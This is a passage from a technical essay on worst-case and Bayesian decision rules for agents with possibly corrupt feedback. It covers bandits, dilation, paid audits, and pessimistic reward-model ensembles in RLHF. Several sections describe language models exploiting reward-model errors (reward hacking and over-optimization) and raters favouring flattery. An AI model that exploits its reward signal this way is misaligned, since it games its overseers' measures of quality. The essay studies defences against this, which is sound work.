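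| Rooms audited | True share of corrupting rooms | Average loss, sample share | Average loss, minimax estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 156 | 100 |
| 16 | 2% | 12 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.020 | 0.245 |

With 16 audits, the minimax estimate has a lower average loss than the sample share whenever the true share is between 20 and 80 percent. Hoff (2013) notes in *Minimax estimation* that this range shrinks as the number of audits grows. With 10,000 audits, the range is only 43 to 57 percent, and the minimax estimate reduces average loss there by at most 2 percent, but if the true share is 2 percent, its average loss is more than 12 times that of the sample share.

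The minimax estimate does badly when few rooms are corrupting because its least favourable prior is centred on 50 percent, where a proportion is hardest to estimate. Using this prior is equivalent to adding 4 imaginary rooms, 2 of them corrupting, to 16 audits, or 100 imaginary rooms, 50 of them corrupting, to 10,000 audits. Planning more audits therefore strengthens the prior belief that half of all rooms are corrupting, although it gives engineers no evidence for that belief.

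The accuracy lost by guarding against the worst case also depends on the loss function. Suppose the engineers divide the squared error by θ(1 − θ), so that an error of a given size counts for more when the true share is near 0 or 1. Hoff shows that the plain sample share is then minimax. Engineers who care more about telling 1 percent from 3 percent than 49 from 51 might well choose such a loss, and they would then lose no accuracy by guarding against the worst case.

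Ignoring the worst case can also lead to large errors. Hoff gives the example of Hodges' estimator, which the engineers might use to estimate a sensor's average bias. It returns the sample mean of n readings, or zero if that mean is within n^(−1/4) of zero. With enough readings, it does as well as the sample mean for any fixed nonzero bias, and far better if the bias is exactly zero. Suppose, though, that the engineers take 10,000 readings, each with a noise standard deviation of 1 unit, and the true bias is 0.05. The estimator will almost certainly return zero, and its squared error will be about 25 times that of the sample mean. The worst-case ratio between the two errors grows without limit as the number of readings increases.

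### A floor under the worst case

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise. The statistician first decides how far the maximum risk may exceed the minimax risk. Among the procedures within that limit, the statistician then picks the one with the lowest average risk under a prior guessed from previous experience. In terms of values, the rule is:

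choose a to maximise Σₛ π(s) v(a, s), subject to minₛ v(a, s) ≥ F

where F is a floor on the worst case. In the payoff table, the highest floor that any action can meet is the default's 4 units. Suppose the engineers accept a floor of 3 and guess that the chance of corruption is 0.1. Following the feedback could yield 0, so the floor rules it out. Hedging has an expected value of 6.6 and the default 4, so the agent hedges. Without the floor it would have followed the feedback and expected 9 units, so the floor costs 2.4. In return, the agent gets at least 3 units even if the guess of 0.1 is badly wrong.

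If the guessed chance of corruption were 0.01, the agent would give up about 2.9 units for the same floor, and if it were 0.5, the agent would give up nothing. If the agent can randomise, the engineers can also set the floor anywhere between 0 and 4 and see how much the agent gives up at each level.

| Floor | Best choice | Expected value at a 0.1 chance of corruption | Cost of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
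| 0 | Follow the feedback | 9.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Follow or hedge with equal probability | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | Hedge | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| 3.5 | Hedge or default with equal probability | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | Default | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Until the floor reaches 3, raising it by one unit lowers expected value by 0.8 units. The last unit lowers it by 2.6. An agent with a contamination set and a doubt of k will give up as much as k/(1 − k) units of expected value to raise the floor by one unit. It therefore starts to accept these two trades at doubts of about 0.44 and 0.72, where it changed its action in the earlier example. Engineers who can't say how far they trust a prior may still know the worst result the boat's owners could bear.

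A floor is less useful when the worst-case loss is much larger than the gains. In the trap bandit, each pull of the better-looking arm gains 0.4 units in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. Allowing ten such pulls would recover only 4 of the roughly 40 units that the worst-case agent gives up in a safe world, and designers would have to accept an expected loss of 96 units in a risky one.

### Pessimistic scoring with several reward models

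Developers of language models often use a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate a response. Training a language model hard against one reward model, or using that reward model to pick the best of many responses, tends to produce responses that exploit its errors. One defence is to score each response with several reward models and combine the scores pessimistically. The most cautious version takes the lowest score, which is maxmin expected utility over the set of reward models.

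Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining scores are limits or approximations of one formula:

combined score = −β log( average of e^(−score/β) )

The result is close to the mean of the scores when β is very large and close to the lowest score when β is near zero. For fairly large β, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so it penalizes disagreement among the scores. The formula has the same form as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' rule for misspecified models when there is only one structured model, with β in place of λ.

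For example, suppose three reward models give a response scores of 8, 8 and 2. The mean is 6, the lowest score is 2, and the combined score with β = 4 is about 4.9. A response that all three models score at 5 would beat it despite having a lower mean. If the model that gave the 2 was wrong, the developers have given up the better response.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the lowest-score rule to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The method trains an ensemble of language models, computes the reward each one implies, and uses the lowest.

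Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested six ways of choosing or combining scores from five automated judges. A small language model answered grade-school maths problems 32 times each, and each rule picked one answer per problem. A perfect selector would have found a correct answer for about 37 percent of the 120 test problems. Using the best single judge found one for 7.5 percent, using the mean of the five scores for 10 percent, and using the lowest of the five scores for 10.8 percent, one problem more than the mean. None of the rules was reliably more accurate than the mean.

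Using several judges mainly reduced inflation, the amount by which the winning answer's score overstated its quality. Compared with single judges, the panel of five reduced inflation by 0.11 on the judges' common scale and raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The lowest-score rule produced more inflation than the plain mean, after adjusting for each rule's usual level of scoring. The test covers just one task and one language model, which solves only about 3 percent of problems per attempt.

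Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In another of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no panel of any size would be worth more than 1.8.

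Pessimism can't correct errors that all the judges share. If all five overrate long answers by the same amount, the lowest score is also too high by that amount. Afrin and Shihab prove that such an error can't be detected from the scores alone, just as the seven flattering raters in the first section couldn't be identified from ratings alone. A penalty for disagreement may therefore reject good answers over differences that averaging would have cancelled, while accepting bad answers that every judge overrates. Searching through more answers makes the problem worse. Their upper bound on inflation grows with √(log K), where K is the number of candidate answers, so it is about 2.2 times as high for 32 candidates as for 2.

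Pessimism with an ensemble also takes more computation, as *UMM-RM* (2025) points out. Developers who use five separate reward models have to train all five and run each on every response.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, get pessimistic scores from a single reward model. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. It makes larger errors on unusual responses, so subtracting a multiple of its error lowers the scores of those responses more. In their tests, a language model with 3 billion parameters answered each question up to 512 times, and the system kept the highest-scoring response. The second network had been trained only on grade-school problems.

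| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 79.3%, falling to 71.5% | 82.6%, falling to 81.1% | 81.3%, falling to 80.3% |
| Harder maths | 11.5%, falling to 8.5% | 12.3%, falling to 10.1% | 13.6%, falling to 11.9% |
| Other reasoning tasks | 17.3%, falling to 1.7% | 18.5%, falling to 11.0% | 22.9%, falling to 22.1% |

In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy at the best number of responses and the second is the accuracy at 512. On all three sets of questions, adding the penalty improved on the reward model even at the reward model's best number of responses, so moderate caution did not reduce accuracy in these tests. Dropping the reward model lowered accuracy by about a percentage point on the grade-school problems. On the other two sets, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it worked best.

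The penalty applies to unfamiliar responses whether they are good or bad. In one example, it moved a long-winded wrong answer from first to 996th out of 1,000. Yu and colleagues think the answer looked unfamiliar partly because it ignored the required format, and a correct answer in an unusual format might be demoted too.

They similarly call a rival method by Audrey Huang and colleagues "overly conservative in practice". That method keeps the selected responses statistically close to the language model's usual output, so it penalizes all unusual responses alike, including better ones. It stopped accuracy from falling as the number of responses grew, but it had trouble beating ordinary selection with a well-chosen number of responses. Liu and colleagues' Max-Min method also earned less true reward than ORPO in some environments, in exchange for a better worst case.

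### Choosing the size of the set

Using a set of priors reduces reward mainly when the set is wider than necessary. In the trap bandit, the worst-case agent pulled the worse arm in safe worlds because its range for the chance of risk was 0 to 100 percent. If the range had stopped at 3 percent, the agent would have preferred the better-looking arm, as the accurate Bayesian did.

Designers can therefore first work out the probability at which the agent's action would change, then check whether the evidence shows that the highest probability in the range is below that threshold. The evidence may come from similar cases. Mackey and colleagues give the example of a new coin, whose chance of landing heads can be estimated in advance from measurements of 1,000 other coins from the same mint.

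For the trap bandit, designers might fully inspect a random sample of similar worlds. If they inspected 74 and found none risky, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the share of risky worlds would be just under 4 percent. An agent that used this limit as the top of its range would pull the better-looking arm. After only 20 clean inspections, the limit would be about 14 percent, and the agent would stay with the worse arm. In the payoff table, the agent follows the feedback if the top of its range is below 50 percent, so five clean inspections would be enough.

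Choosing a 95 percent limit is also a decision about how cautious to be, since a 99 percent limit would require 113 clean inspections instead of 74. A fixed confidence level does not vary with the stakes, and Manski made the same criticism of hypothesis tests.

Sometimes there is no evidence to narrow the set. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) point out that an unrestricted set leads to absurd results because it includes a prior under which every reward is zero, which has the same effect as the impossible maze in the previous section. They therefore use regret, and in their experiments the resulting policies were more robust than policies based on a uniform prior. In the payoff table, switching from worst-case value to worst-case regret moves the agent from the default to hedging and reduces its over-conservatism from 6 units to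 3.

Designers who know the right answers for some cases can also use them to tune the agent's caution. Yu and colleagues varied the weight of their penalty from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone). With 512 responses to each grade-school problem, accuracy rose from 71.2 percent at a weight of 0 to 76.0 at 0.4 and 81.0 at 0.8, then fell to 79.8 at 1. But on the other two sets of questions, the penalty alone worked best, so a weight tuned on one kind of task may be wrong for another.

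A formal guarantee takes far more data. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on how much the combined score's error varies between answers to the same problem, which limits how much a search can exploit that error. With 80 pairs of maths answers, the typical estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the limit was too loose to be useful. They calculate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

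Unlike these maths problems, open-ended prompts don't have answers that a program can check. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families as possible measures of true quality on such prompts, and the judges' rankings had a correlation of −0.21. A designer who calibrated a set against one judge could get a very different set by using the other.

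## Updating and learning from a source that may be corrupt

An agent usually gets new evidence between choices. A Bayesian responds by updating its prior. An agent with a set of priors can either update every prior in the set or keep to the plan that looked best before the evidence arrived, and the two approaches can lead to different actions. An agent using minimax regret has a similar choice. Two rules that recommend the same action for a single decision can therefore recommend different actions as soon as the agent learns something.

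### A report that makes the agent worse off

Suppose an agent can take either a sure 4 units or a bet that pays 10 if a fair coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. Before the agent chooses, a source reports how the coin landed. The source reports the true result with probability h and the opposite result otherwise, and h could be anything from 0 to 1.

Without the report, the bet is worth 5 units under every prior in the set, because all the priors treat the coin as fair. A maxmin agent and any Bayesian would both take it. If the source then reports heads, Bayes' rule puts the chance of heads at h, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The bet's lowest expected value is now 0, so a maxmin agent that updates every prior takes the 4 units instead. If the source reports tails, the chance of heads is 1 − h, which has the same range, so the agent again takes the 4 units.

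| Agent | Before the report | After "heads" | After "tails" | Average value with the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, h = 0.9 | Bet (5) | Bet (9) | Sure payment (4) | 6.5 |
| Bayesian, h = 0.5 | Bet (5) | Bet (5) | Bet (5) | 5 |
| Maxmin, h from 0 to 1 | Bet (5) | Sure payment (4) | Sure payment (4) | 4 |

The maxmin agent can foresee that hearing the report will leave it with 4 units instead of 5, whatever the source reports, so it would sacrifice up to 1 unit to avoid hearing it. By Good's theorem, a Bayesian with a single prior would never sacrifice anything to avoid free evidence.

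Statisticians call this effect dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman wrote about it in 1993, and Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, give an example from Peter Walley. Somebody tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the chance of heads on the second is one half. After the agent sees the first toss, that chance could be anything from zero to one.

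The free alarm in the boat example causes no such trouble because the engineer knows its error rates, whereas nobody knows how often the source inverts the coin. The engineer's range for the chance of corruption, 5 to 60 percent, becomes about 30 to 92 percent if the alarm goes off and about 1 to 25 percent if it stays silent. The agent then does what it would have planned to do.

Partial knowledge of the source can be enough to make its report worth hearing. If the agent knew that the source was honest at least 70 percent of the time, it would bet after "heads" and take the sure payment after "tails", which guarantees an average of 5.5 units. If the minimum were 60 percent, the guarantee would fall to 5, and with any lower minimum the agent would again prefer not to hear the report.

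### Plans, restricted sets and accepted costs

One reply is that the agent should decide in advance what to do after each possible report, and then do it. The best plan here is to bet regardless of the report, which is worth 5 units for every h. An agent using Gamma-minimax already chooses such a plan.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the difference using two games against a bookie who wants the agent to lose. The bookie chooses a prior before the report in the first game and after hearing it in the second, where he can pick an inverting source if the report was "heads" and an honest one if it was "tails". Planning is right for the first game, and updating every prior is right for the second. A sensor with a standing fault fits the first game, because whether it is honest or corrupt was settled before it gave a reading. Updating every prior would therefore protect the agent against a bookie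 who chooses after the report, when no such opponent exists.

Committing to a plan has drawbacks too. After the report, the agent must take a bet that might be worth nothing according to its updated set. It also has to work out the best plan, which Grünwald and Halpern show may be neither to update on the exact observation nor to ignore it.

Another reply is to restrict which sets of priors an agent may use. Dynamic consistency requires that if an agent will prefer one plan to another whatever it learns, it already prefers that plan. The maxmin agent with the coin violates this requirement, because it prefers the bet beforehand but the sure payment after either report. In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that maxmin agents are dynamically consistent if their sets are "rectangular" and every prior gives every observation some chance.

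A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every combination of a possible distribution for the report with a possible updated belief for each report. The coin set isn't rectangular, because the chance of heads is h after "heads" and 1 − h after "tails", so one fixes the other. To make it rectangular, the agent would have to add a prior under which the coin lands tails whatever the report. The bet's worst value would then be 0 even before the report. The agent would take the sure payment with or without the report, so it would have no reason to avoid hearing it, but only because it had given up its knowledge that the coin is fair.

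Making a narrower set consistent can do less damage. If the probability of honesty lay between 45 and 55 percent, the rectangular version of the set would put the chance of heads at 45 percent or more, and the agent would bet throughout. But the designers would need evidence for that range.

A defender of maxmin can also accept that the agent will pay others to withhold a report. Grünwald and Halpern think dilation can be quite reasonable as a description of what the agent knows, because after the report the agent has to judge whether this source told the truth this time, rather than how fair coins land in general, and it has no idea. Their objection is that dilation combines badly with a worst-case rule. Both they and Seidenfeld wrote about the resulting inconsistency in 2004.

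Building the set in a more principled way doesn't remove the problem. Van Oosten and Wang point out that a worst-case set doesn't by itself determine how it should change with new information, and they update theirs by Bayes' rule. But the agent learns nothing about h from a single report, since the source reports "heads" half the time whatever h is. If the agent treats all values of h as equally likely and builds its set from thirds of that distribution, as before, the bet is worth 5 units before the report and as little as 1.7 after it. A thousand more reports would leave h just as uncertain, and the agent would have to see some of the coins to learn about it.

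### The infra-Bayesian update

The worst-case agent that Aryal and colleagues built for the trap bandit uses the infra-Bayesian update, which keeps later choices in line with the original plan. Ordinary updating discards the branches that an observation rules out, but this update carries their value forward as a fixed amount attached to each prior.

Each item in the agent's set has three parts: a probability distribution μ over complete histories, a weight λ and an offset b. Its value for a plan is λ times the plan's expected payoff under μ, plus b. Let L be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, and let g be the payoff of each history under the agent's plan. The update is

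(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

The first part keeps the histories that are still possible, at their original probabilities. The second part adds what the agent expected to earn in the histories that are no longer possible. The agent then rescales all the values together, which doesn't change their ranking.

In the coin example, suppose the agent plans to bet after either report, and the source reports "heads". Each report has probability one half, so the agent compares its actions as follows.

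| Source | Value carried over from the "tails" branch | Bet now | Take the sure payment now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0 = 5 | 0.5 × 4 + 0 = 2 |
| Always inverts | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 0 + 5 = 5 | 0.5 × 4 + 5 = 7 |
| Worst case | | 5 | 2 |

Other values of h fall between these rows, so the agent bets, as it planned. The offset accounts for both the harm an inverting source does to the bet after "heads" and the equal benefit it would have brought to the bet after "tails".

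With a single prior, the offset is the same for every action and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. With several priors, the update also keeps track of how well each one predicted the observation. If one prior gave the observation a 50 percent chance and another gave it a 1 percent chance, differences in future payoffs count 50 times as much under the first as under the second. An agent that updates and rescales each prior separately gives both equal weight afterwards, regardless of how well they predicted the observation.

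The drawback is that the agent's state after an observation depends on its payoffs and plans as well as on the evidence. Suppose it had planned to take the sure payment after "tails". The offset would then be 2 for both kinds of source, the bet after "heads" would have a worst value of 2, and the sure payment would have a value of 4. The agent would take the payment and finish with 4 units. The update preserves whatever plan the agent started with, even a poor one, so the agent benefits only if it finds the best plan for every branch at the start. Its later choices also continue to depend on the original set, even if the data are evidence that the set was a poor choice.

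The calculation can also be hard. Aryal and colleagues keep it manageable by storing only the extreme points of the set, which is enough because the update never creates new ones. Their program handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing states. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study how fast an agent can learn when each hypothesis gives only a set of possible outcome distributions for each action and an adversary picks a distribution from that set every round. They found an efficient learner for a special case where the rewards and constraints are linear and the actions and outcomes each fill a ball. Its regret grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds leads to roughly ten times as much regret. No learner can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. However,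 several small generalisations of the special case are NP-hard, so no efficient method solves them unless P equals NP.

Kosoy and Pathak also use a weak benchmark. They compare the learner with someone who knows the correct hypothesis and chooses the action with the highest guaranteed value. That value may be much lower than what the best action would have earned. Their learner also calculates its reward from an outcome it observes correctly, which a robot with a wet sensor can't do.

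### Judging regret before or after the data

An agent using minimax regret must also choose when to judge a decision. In the coin example, we can compare the agent with an oracle that hears the same report and knows h. If the source is always honest or always inverts, the oracle wins 10 units on half the tosses and takes the sure 4 on the others, for an average of 7. An agent that plans to bet after either report averages 5, so its largest average regret is 2. No other plan has a smaller largest average regret.

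An agent may instead wait for the report before considering its regret. Betting could then leave it with 4 units of regret, and taking the sure payment could leave it with 6. If it can't randomise, it bets, as it would under the plan. If it can, it bets with probability 0.6, which limits its expected regret to 2.4 units. Randomising this way after every report earns it an average of 4.6 units, less than the 5 it would have earned by ignoring the reports. Minimax regret can therefore make information harmful too, though it does less harm here than maxmin.

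Whether regret is judged before or after the signals arrive matters more as data accumulate. Che and colleagues, who study signals of unknown quality, judge it in advance, and they point out that judging it afterwards would make the sample size irrelevant. Suppose 9,000 out of 10,000 signals are "true". If the worst case is chosen separately for each record of signals, it can still be that a worthless source produced this majority by a very unlikely coincidence. The agent would settle on a belief of 3/4, exactly as it would after a single "true" signal, and its largest regret would still be 1/16. When regret is judged in advance, such a coincidence has almost no weight because it almost never happens.

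Che and colleagues justify the advance standpoint by arguing that a source's quality may be uncertain but is normally stable, so it can't vary to suit each record. However, the agent must fix its rule for a given number of signals. If more arrive than it planned for, it must either extend the old rule or work out a new one, which may interpret the earlier signals differently.

### Bandits that tolerate corruption

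So far the agent has made one choice after one batch of evidence. An agent that chooses repeatedly can also use its later rewards to correct early mistakes. Some researchers who work on bandit problems study how much corruption such an agent can tolerate without knowing the amount in advance.

In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme model problems such as click fraud and fake restaurant reviews, where most feedback is genuine. Each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards between 0 and 1. In every round, an adversary sees the genuine rewards and may change them before the agent picks an arm. The total corruption C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the adversary made to any arm's reward in that round.

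Standard methods fail after surprisingly little corruption. One of them, active arm elimination, tries the arms in turn, puts a confidence interval around each arm's average reward, and permanently drops an arm once its interval lies wholly below another's. An adversary who corrupts the first few rewards can make the agent drop the best arm. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) describes the same weakness in the popular UCB method, which favours arms whose reward could be high. Once total corruption exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of rounds, T, an adversary can keep the agent on inferior arms, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

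If the agent knows C, it can widen each interval by C/n, where n is the number of times it has tried the arm. This protects the best arm, but the agent explores as though the corruption had occurred even when none of the feedback is corrupt.

Lykouris and colleagues avoid that waste by running many copies of the elimination method. In each round the agent picks copy number ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) and updates only that copy. With a million rounds there are about 20 copies. The first ones learn quickly, but corrupt feedback easily misleads them. The agent picks the sixth in only about one round in 64, so if total corruption is 64 units, about 1 unit reaches that copy on average, and its slightly widened intervals can absorb that much. When a slow copy drops an arm, all the faster copies must drop it too. The agent therefore acts mostly on the fast copies' conclusions until the slower, more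 reliable copies correct them.

The scheme's loss depends on how long the reliable copy takes to tell the arms apart. To separate two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ, the copy needs on the order of 1/Δ² readings. It takes part in about one round in C, so the correction comes after about C/Δ² rounds. Each round on the worse arm loses Δ on average, so the total loss is about C/Δ. The full guarantee has further factors, including the number of arms K. Without corruption, the guarantee is only a logarithmic factor worse than that of a standard method.

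Later algorithms greatly reduced the corruption term. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) introduced BARBAR, which learns in blocks of rounds called epochs and never permanently drops an arm. The length of each epoch depended on the rewards measured in the one before, so an adversary could use corruption in one epoch to make the next much longer. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fixed the lengths in advance and gave the spare rounds to whichever arm looked best. That removed the factor K and left a corruption term of order C, the lowest possible.

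The last column of the table applies each bound to a case with 10 arms, nine of them 0.1 worse than the best, and 100 units of corruption. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the regret that would occur without corruption.

| Algorithm | How the corruption term grows | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | K × C × the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms | 90,000 |
| BARBAR | K × C | 1,000 |
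| Hu and Chen | C | 100 |

These are upper limits on regret, so the improvement in practice may be smaller. No algorithm can avoid regret proportional to the corruption C. Lykouris and colleagues describe two arms, one always worth 1 and the other 0, and an adversary who makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The agent can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average. If several agents pool their readings, one corrupt reading can mislead all of them. In *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026), the unavoidable loss for a team of N agents that share every reading grows with N times the corruption.

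A stronger adversary sees which action the agent took before deciding whether to corrupt the reward. Many algorithms estimate rewards by giving extra weight to actions they seldom take. If the agent takes an action in 1 percent of rounds, each reading gets a weight of 100, so an adversary who waits for those rounds can shift the estimate by 100 units for every unit of corruption. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) solves this problem for actions described by d features, where the reward is a weighted sum of the features and the weights may change every round. Its algorithm limits how much any one reading can move an estimate. For K actions, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC, up to logarithmic factors, and the dC term matches the known lower bound.

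Di and Gu's agent has to know C, or at least an upper bound on it. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) explains why this is hard to avoid against an adversary who sees the action. If an algorithm that doesn't know C has regret of at most R on every uncorrupted problem, an adversary can force its regret to be proportional to T with corruption of order R/d. A lower R therefore means that less corruption is enough to break the algorithm. A designer can guess C instead. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a guarantee for an earlier algorithm that holds if the true corruption stays below the guess, for example √T, and is useless above it. The guess serves much the same purpose as the top of an engineer's range of priors, and is hard to justify in the same way.

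### Permanent corruption

Against the weaker adversary, these algorithms reduce the disagreement between minimax regret and Bayes. Unlike the worst-case agent in the trap bandit, a corruption-tolerant algorithm has extra regret that depends mainly on how much corruption occurs, and nobody has to supply a prior over that amount. A Bayesian who expects honest feedback and a pessimist who doesn't could both accept such an algorithm if they agreed that the corruption would be small compared with the number of rounds.

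The agreement no longer holds if the corruption is permanent. Suppose the boat chooses every day between racing and circling in the lagoon. Racing has a true reward of 0.6, and its score is correct. Circling has a true reward of 0.2, but its score is 0.8 whenever the score is corrupt. Each corrupt day adds 0.6 to C.

| Corrupt days out of 10,000 | Total corruption C | C per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.006 |
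| 1,000 | 600 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.6 |

If the corruption lasts for 100 days, the boat can recover, because it gradually learns what the lagoon is worth from the uncorrupted scores that follow. If the corruption never stops, a bound of order C allows a loss of 0.6 per day, which is more than the 0.4 the boat could lose. The boat therefore stays within its guarantee even though it circles for all 10,000 days.

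Running slower copies doesn't help, because they see fewer corrupt scores from the lagoon but still no honest ones. They take longer to conclude that the lagoon is better, and then they confirm the faster copies' mistake.

Corruption can hide which choice is better without reversing their apparent ranking. A displayed reward of 0.6 for the lagoon would make the two choices indistinguishable. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026), an adversary changes each reward by less than half the original gap between two actions, which shrinks the gap until it can't be detected in T rounds.

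The bandit results assume a limit on total corruption over time but allow it to affect any arm. Everitt and colleagues' results instead assume a limit on the number of corrupt states, which can stay corrupt forever. Quantilisation and decoupled feedback therefore suit the lagoon better than a corruption-tolerant bandit does, provided the designers can justify that limit. Bandit algorithms suit intermittent click fraud, but not raters who always prefer flattery, because that fault is permanent and affects the answers that score best.

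### Paying to check the feedback

When more feedback of the same kind can't show whether the feedback is corrupt, the agent may be able to get an outside check. Suppose that, before choosing from the payoff table, it can give up some payoff for an audit that reveals for certain whether its feedback is corrupt. It would then follow the feedback if it is honest, for 10 units, and take the default if it is corrupt, for 4. The value of the audit differs widely between the rules.

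| Rule | What the agent assumes about the chance of corruption | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian expected value | 1% | 0.04 |
| Bayesian expected value | 10% | 0.4 |
| Bayesian expected value | 50% | 2 |
| Maxmin expected utility or Gamma-minimax | 5% to 60% | 1.8 |
| Maximin | Nothing | 0 |
| Minimax regret, with randomising | Nothing | 2 |
| Minimax regret, without randomising | Nothing | 3 |

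A Bayesian agent values an audit of its feedback most when it is least sure what to do. At a 10 percent chance of corruption, it would follow the feedback anyway, so the audit helps only in the one case in ten where the feedback is corrupt, and there it saves 4 units. An agent using maximin places no value on the audit because its worst case is 4 units with or without it.

The maxmin agent's worst case is a 60 percent chance of corruption, where its expected value is 6.4 with the audit and 4.6 without it, so the audit is worth 1.8. A wider range of probabilities doesn't always make the audit worth more. If the top of the range rose to 90 percent, the audit would be worth only 0.6, and with a range from 0 to 100 percent it would be worth nothing, as under maximin. The worst case would then be certain corruption, where the agent would choose the default with or without the audit.

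Under minimax regret, an agent that buys an audit has no regret except the fee, so it will pay any fee below the regret it would otherwise risk. It will do this even when the engineers have good evidence that the feedback is honest.

The auditor may be unreliable too. If the engineers with the 5 to 60 percent range know only that an audit is right at least 90 percent of the time, whether or not the feedback is corrupt, the maxmin agent would give up about 1.3 units for the audit instead of 1.8. If the audit might be right as little as 60 percent of the time, the agent would give up nothing. An auditor whose honesty could be anything from 0 to 1 is like the source in the coin example, and a maxmin agent that updates every prior might give up something to avoid hearing its report. A Gamma-minimax agent wouldn't, because it can plan to ignore the report.

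These figures are for a single choice, and they are higher if the corruption is permanent. If the same fault would affect 1,000 choices and the agent has no other way to discover it, even the Bayesian who puts the chance of corruption at 1 percent would sacrifice up to 40 units for one conclusive audit at the start. If the fault comes and goes, one audit provides little evidence about later choices, and the agent would have to sacrifice more units for each new one.

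## Which rule should govern a deployed system

Designers choose which system to release, what objective to train it on, and how it will act once it is running. They can apply a decision rule to each choice, but the rule that suits one may not suit the others.

### Designing, training and running

Suppose the boat's designers put the chance of corrupt feedback at 0.6 and believe that any fault in the score would also fool the boat's self-test. They can install a Bayesian program, which estimates the chance of corruption from the self-test and maximises expected value, or a minimax-regret program, which ignores the self-test and doesn't randomise. The self-test always comes back clean, so the Bayesian program might estimate the chance of corruption at 0.1 and follow the feedback. By the designers' estimate, following the feedback is worth 4 units, while hedging, as the minimax-regret program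 does, is worth 4.6, so designers who maximise expected value will install the minimax-regret program.

The designers would have no reason to choose a worst-case rule if they could build their own doubts into the Bayesian program. A program that accounted for the unreliable self-test would ignore the clean result, stay at 0.6 and hedge. So the case for a worst-case rule here depends on the boat's program using a cruder model of the problem than its designers do.

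Designers who use minimax regret could also install a Bayesian boat without believing its prior. Suppose the boat has the free alarm from earlier sections and can't randomise. The plan with the smallest worst-case regret is then to follow the feedback when the alarm is silent and take the default when it goes off. A Bayesian boat does the same under any prior between about 0.27 and 0.82.

The usual training objective is Bayesian in form. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the agent's goal as maximizing the expected sum of rewards. That expectation averages over the situations that come up in training, so their mix acts as a prior. If the score is corrupt in 5 percent of practice races and the designers always reward the true result, training pushes the boat towards the best response to a 5 percent chance of corruption. The boat doesn't need to use that number when it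 races. Similarly, a policy that Liu and colleagues trained against the worst reward function in a set doesn't search for a worst case once deployed.

### Many copies with one prior

Designers may release thousands of copies of one system. Suppose 1,000 boats all follow their feedback, and each has a 0.1 chance of a corrupt score. The expected total is 9,000 units. If the faults are independent, the total will typically be within about 95 units of that. If a single software bug corrupts either every boat's score or none, the total will be either zero or 10,000 units.

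These two fleets have the same expected value if the owners value every unit equally, but owners who could go bankrupt probably don't. Suppose their utility is the square root of the fleet's total. They should still switch from following to hedging when the chance of corruption reaches about 0.5 if faults are independent, but at about 0.23 if the fault is shared. A Bayesian can therefore allow for shared faults, but only by applying the rule to the whole fleet, because a boat that considers only its own race will choose the same action whether or not the fault is shared.

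A shared mistake in the prior is harder to deal with, because nobody has put a probability on it. If the true chance of corruption is 0.6 and every boat uses a prior of 0.1, they all follow the feedback and lose an average of 0.6 units compared with hedging. If separate teams had set the priors, some boats would probably have hedged. But if the shared prior had been right, separate priors would have made some boats choose badly. Varying the boats' choices narrows the range of results without necessarily raising the average. The owners could do this deliberately by sending a third of the boats to the lagoon, the share given by minimax regret.

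### People who disagree about the prior

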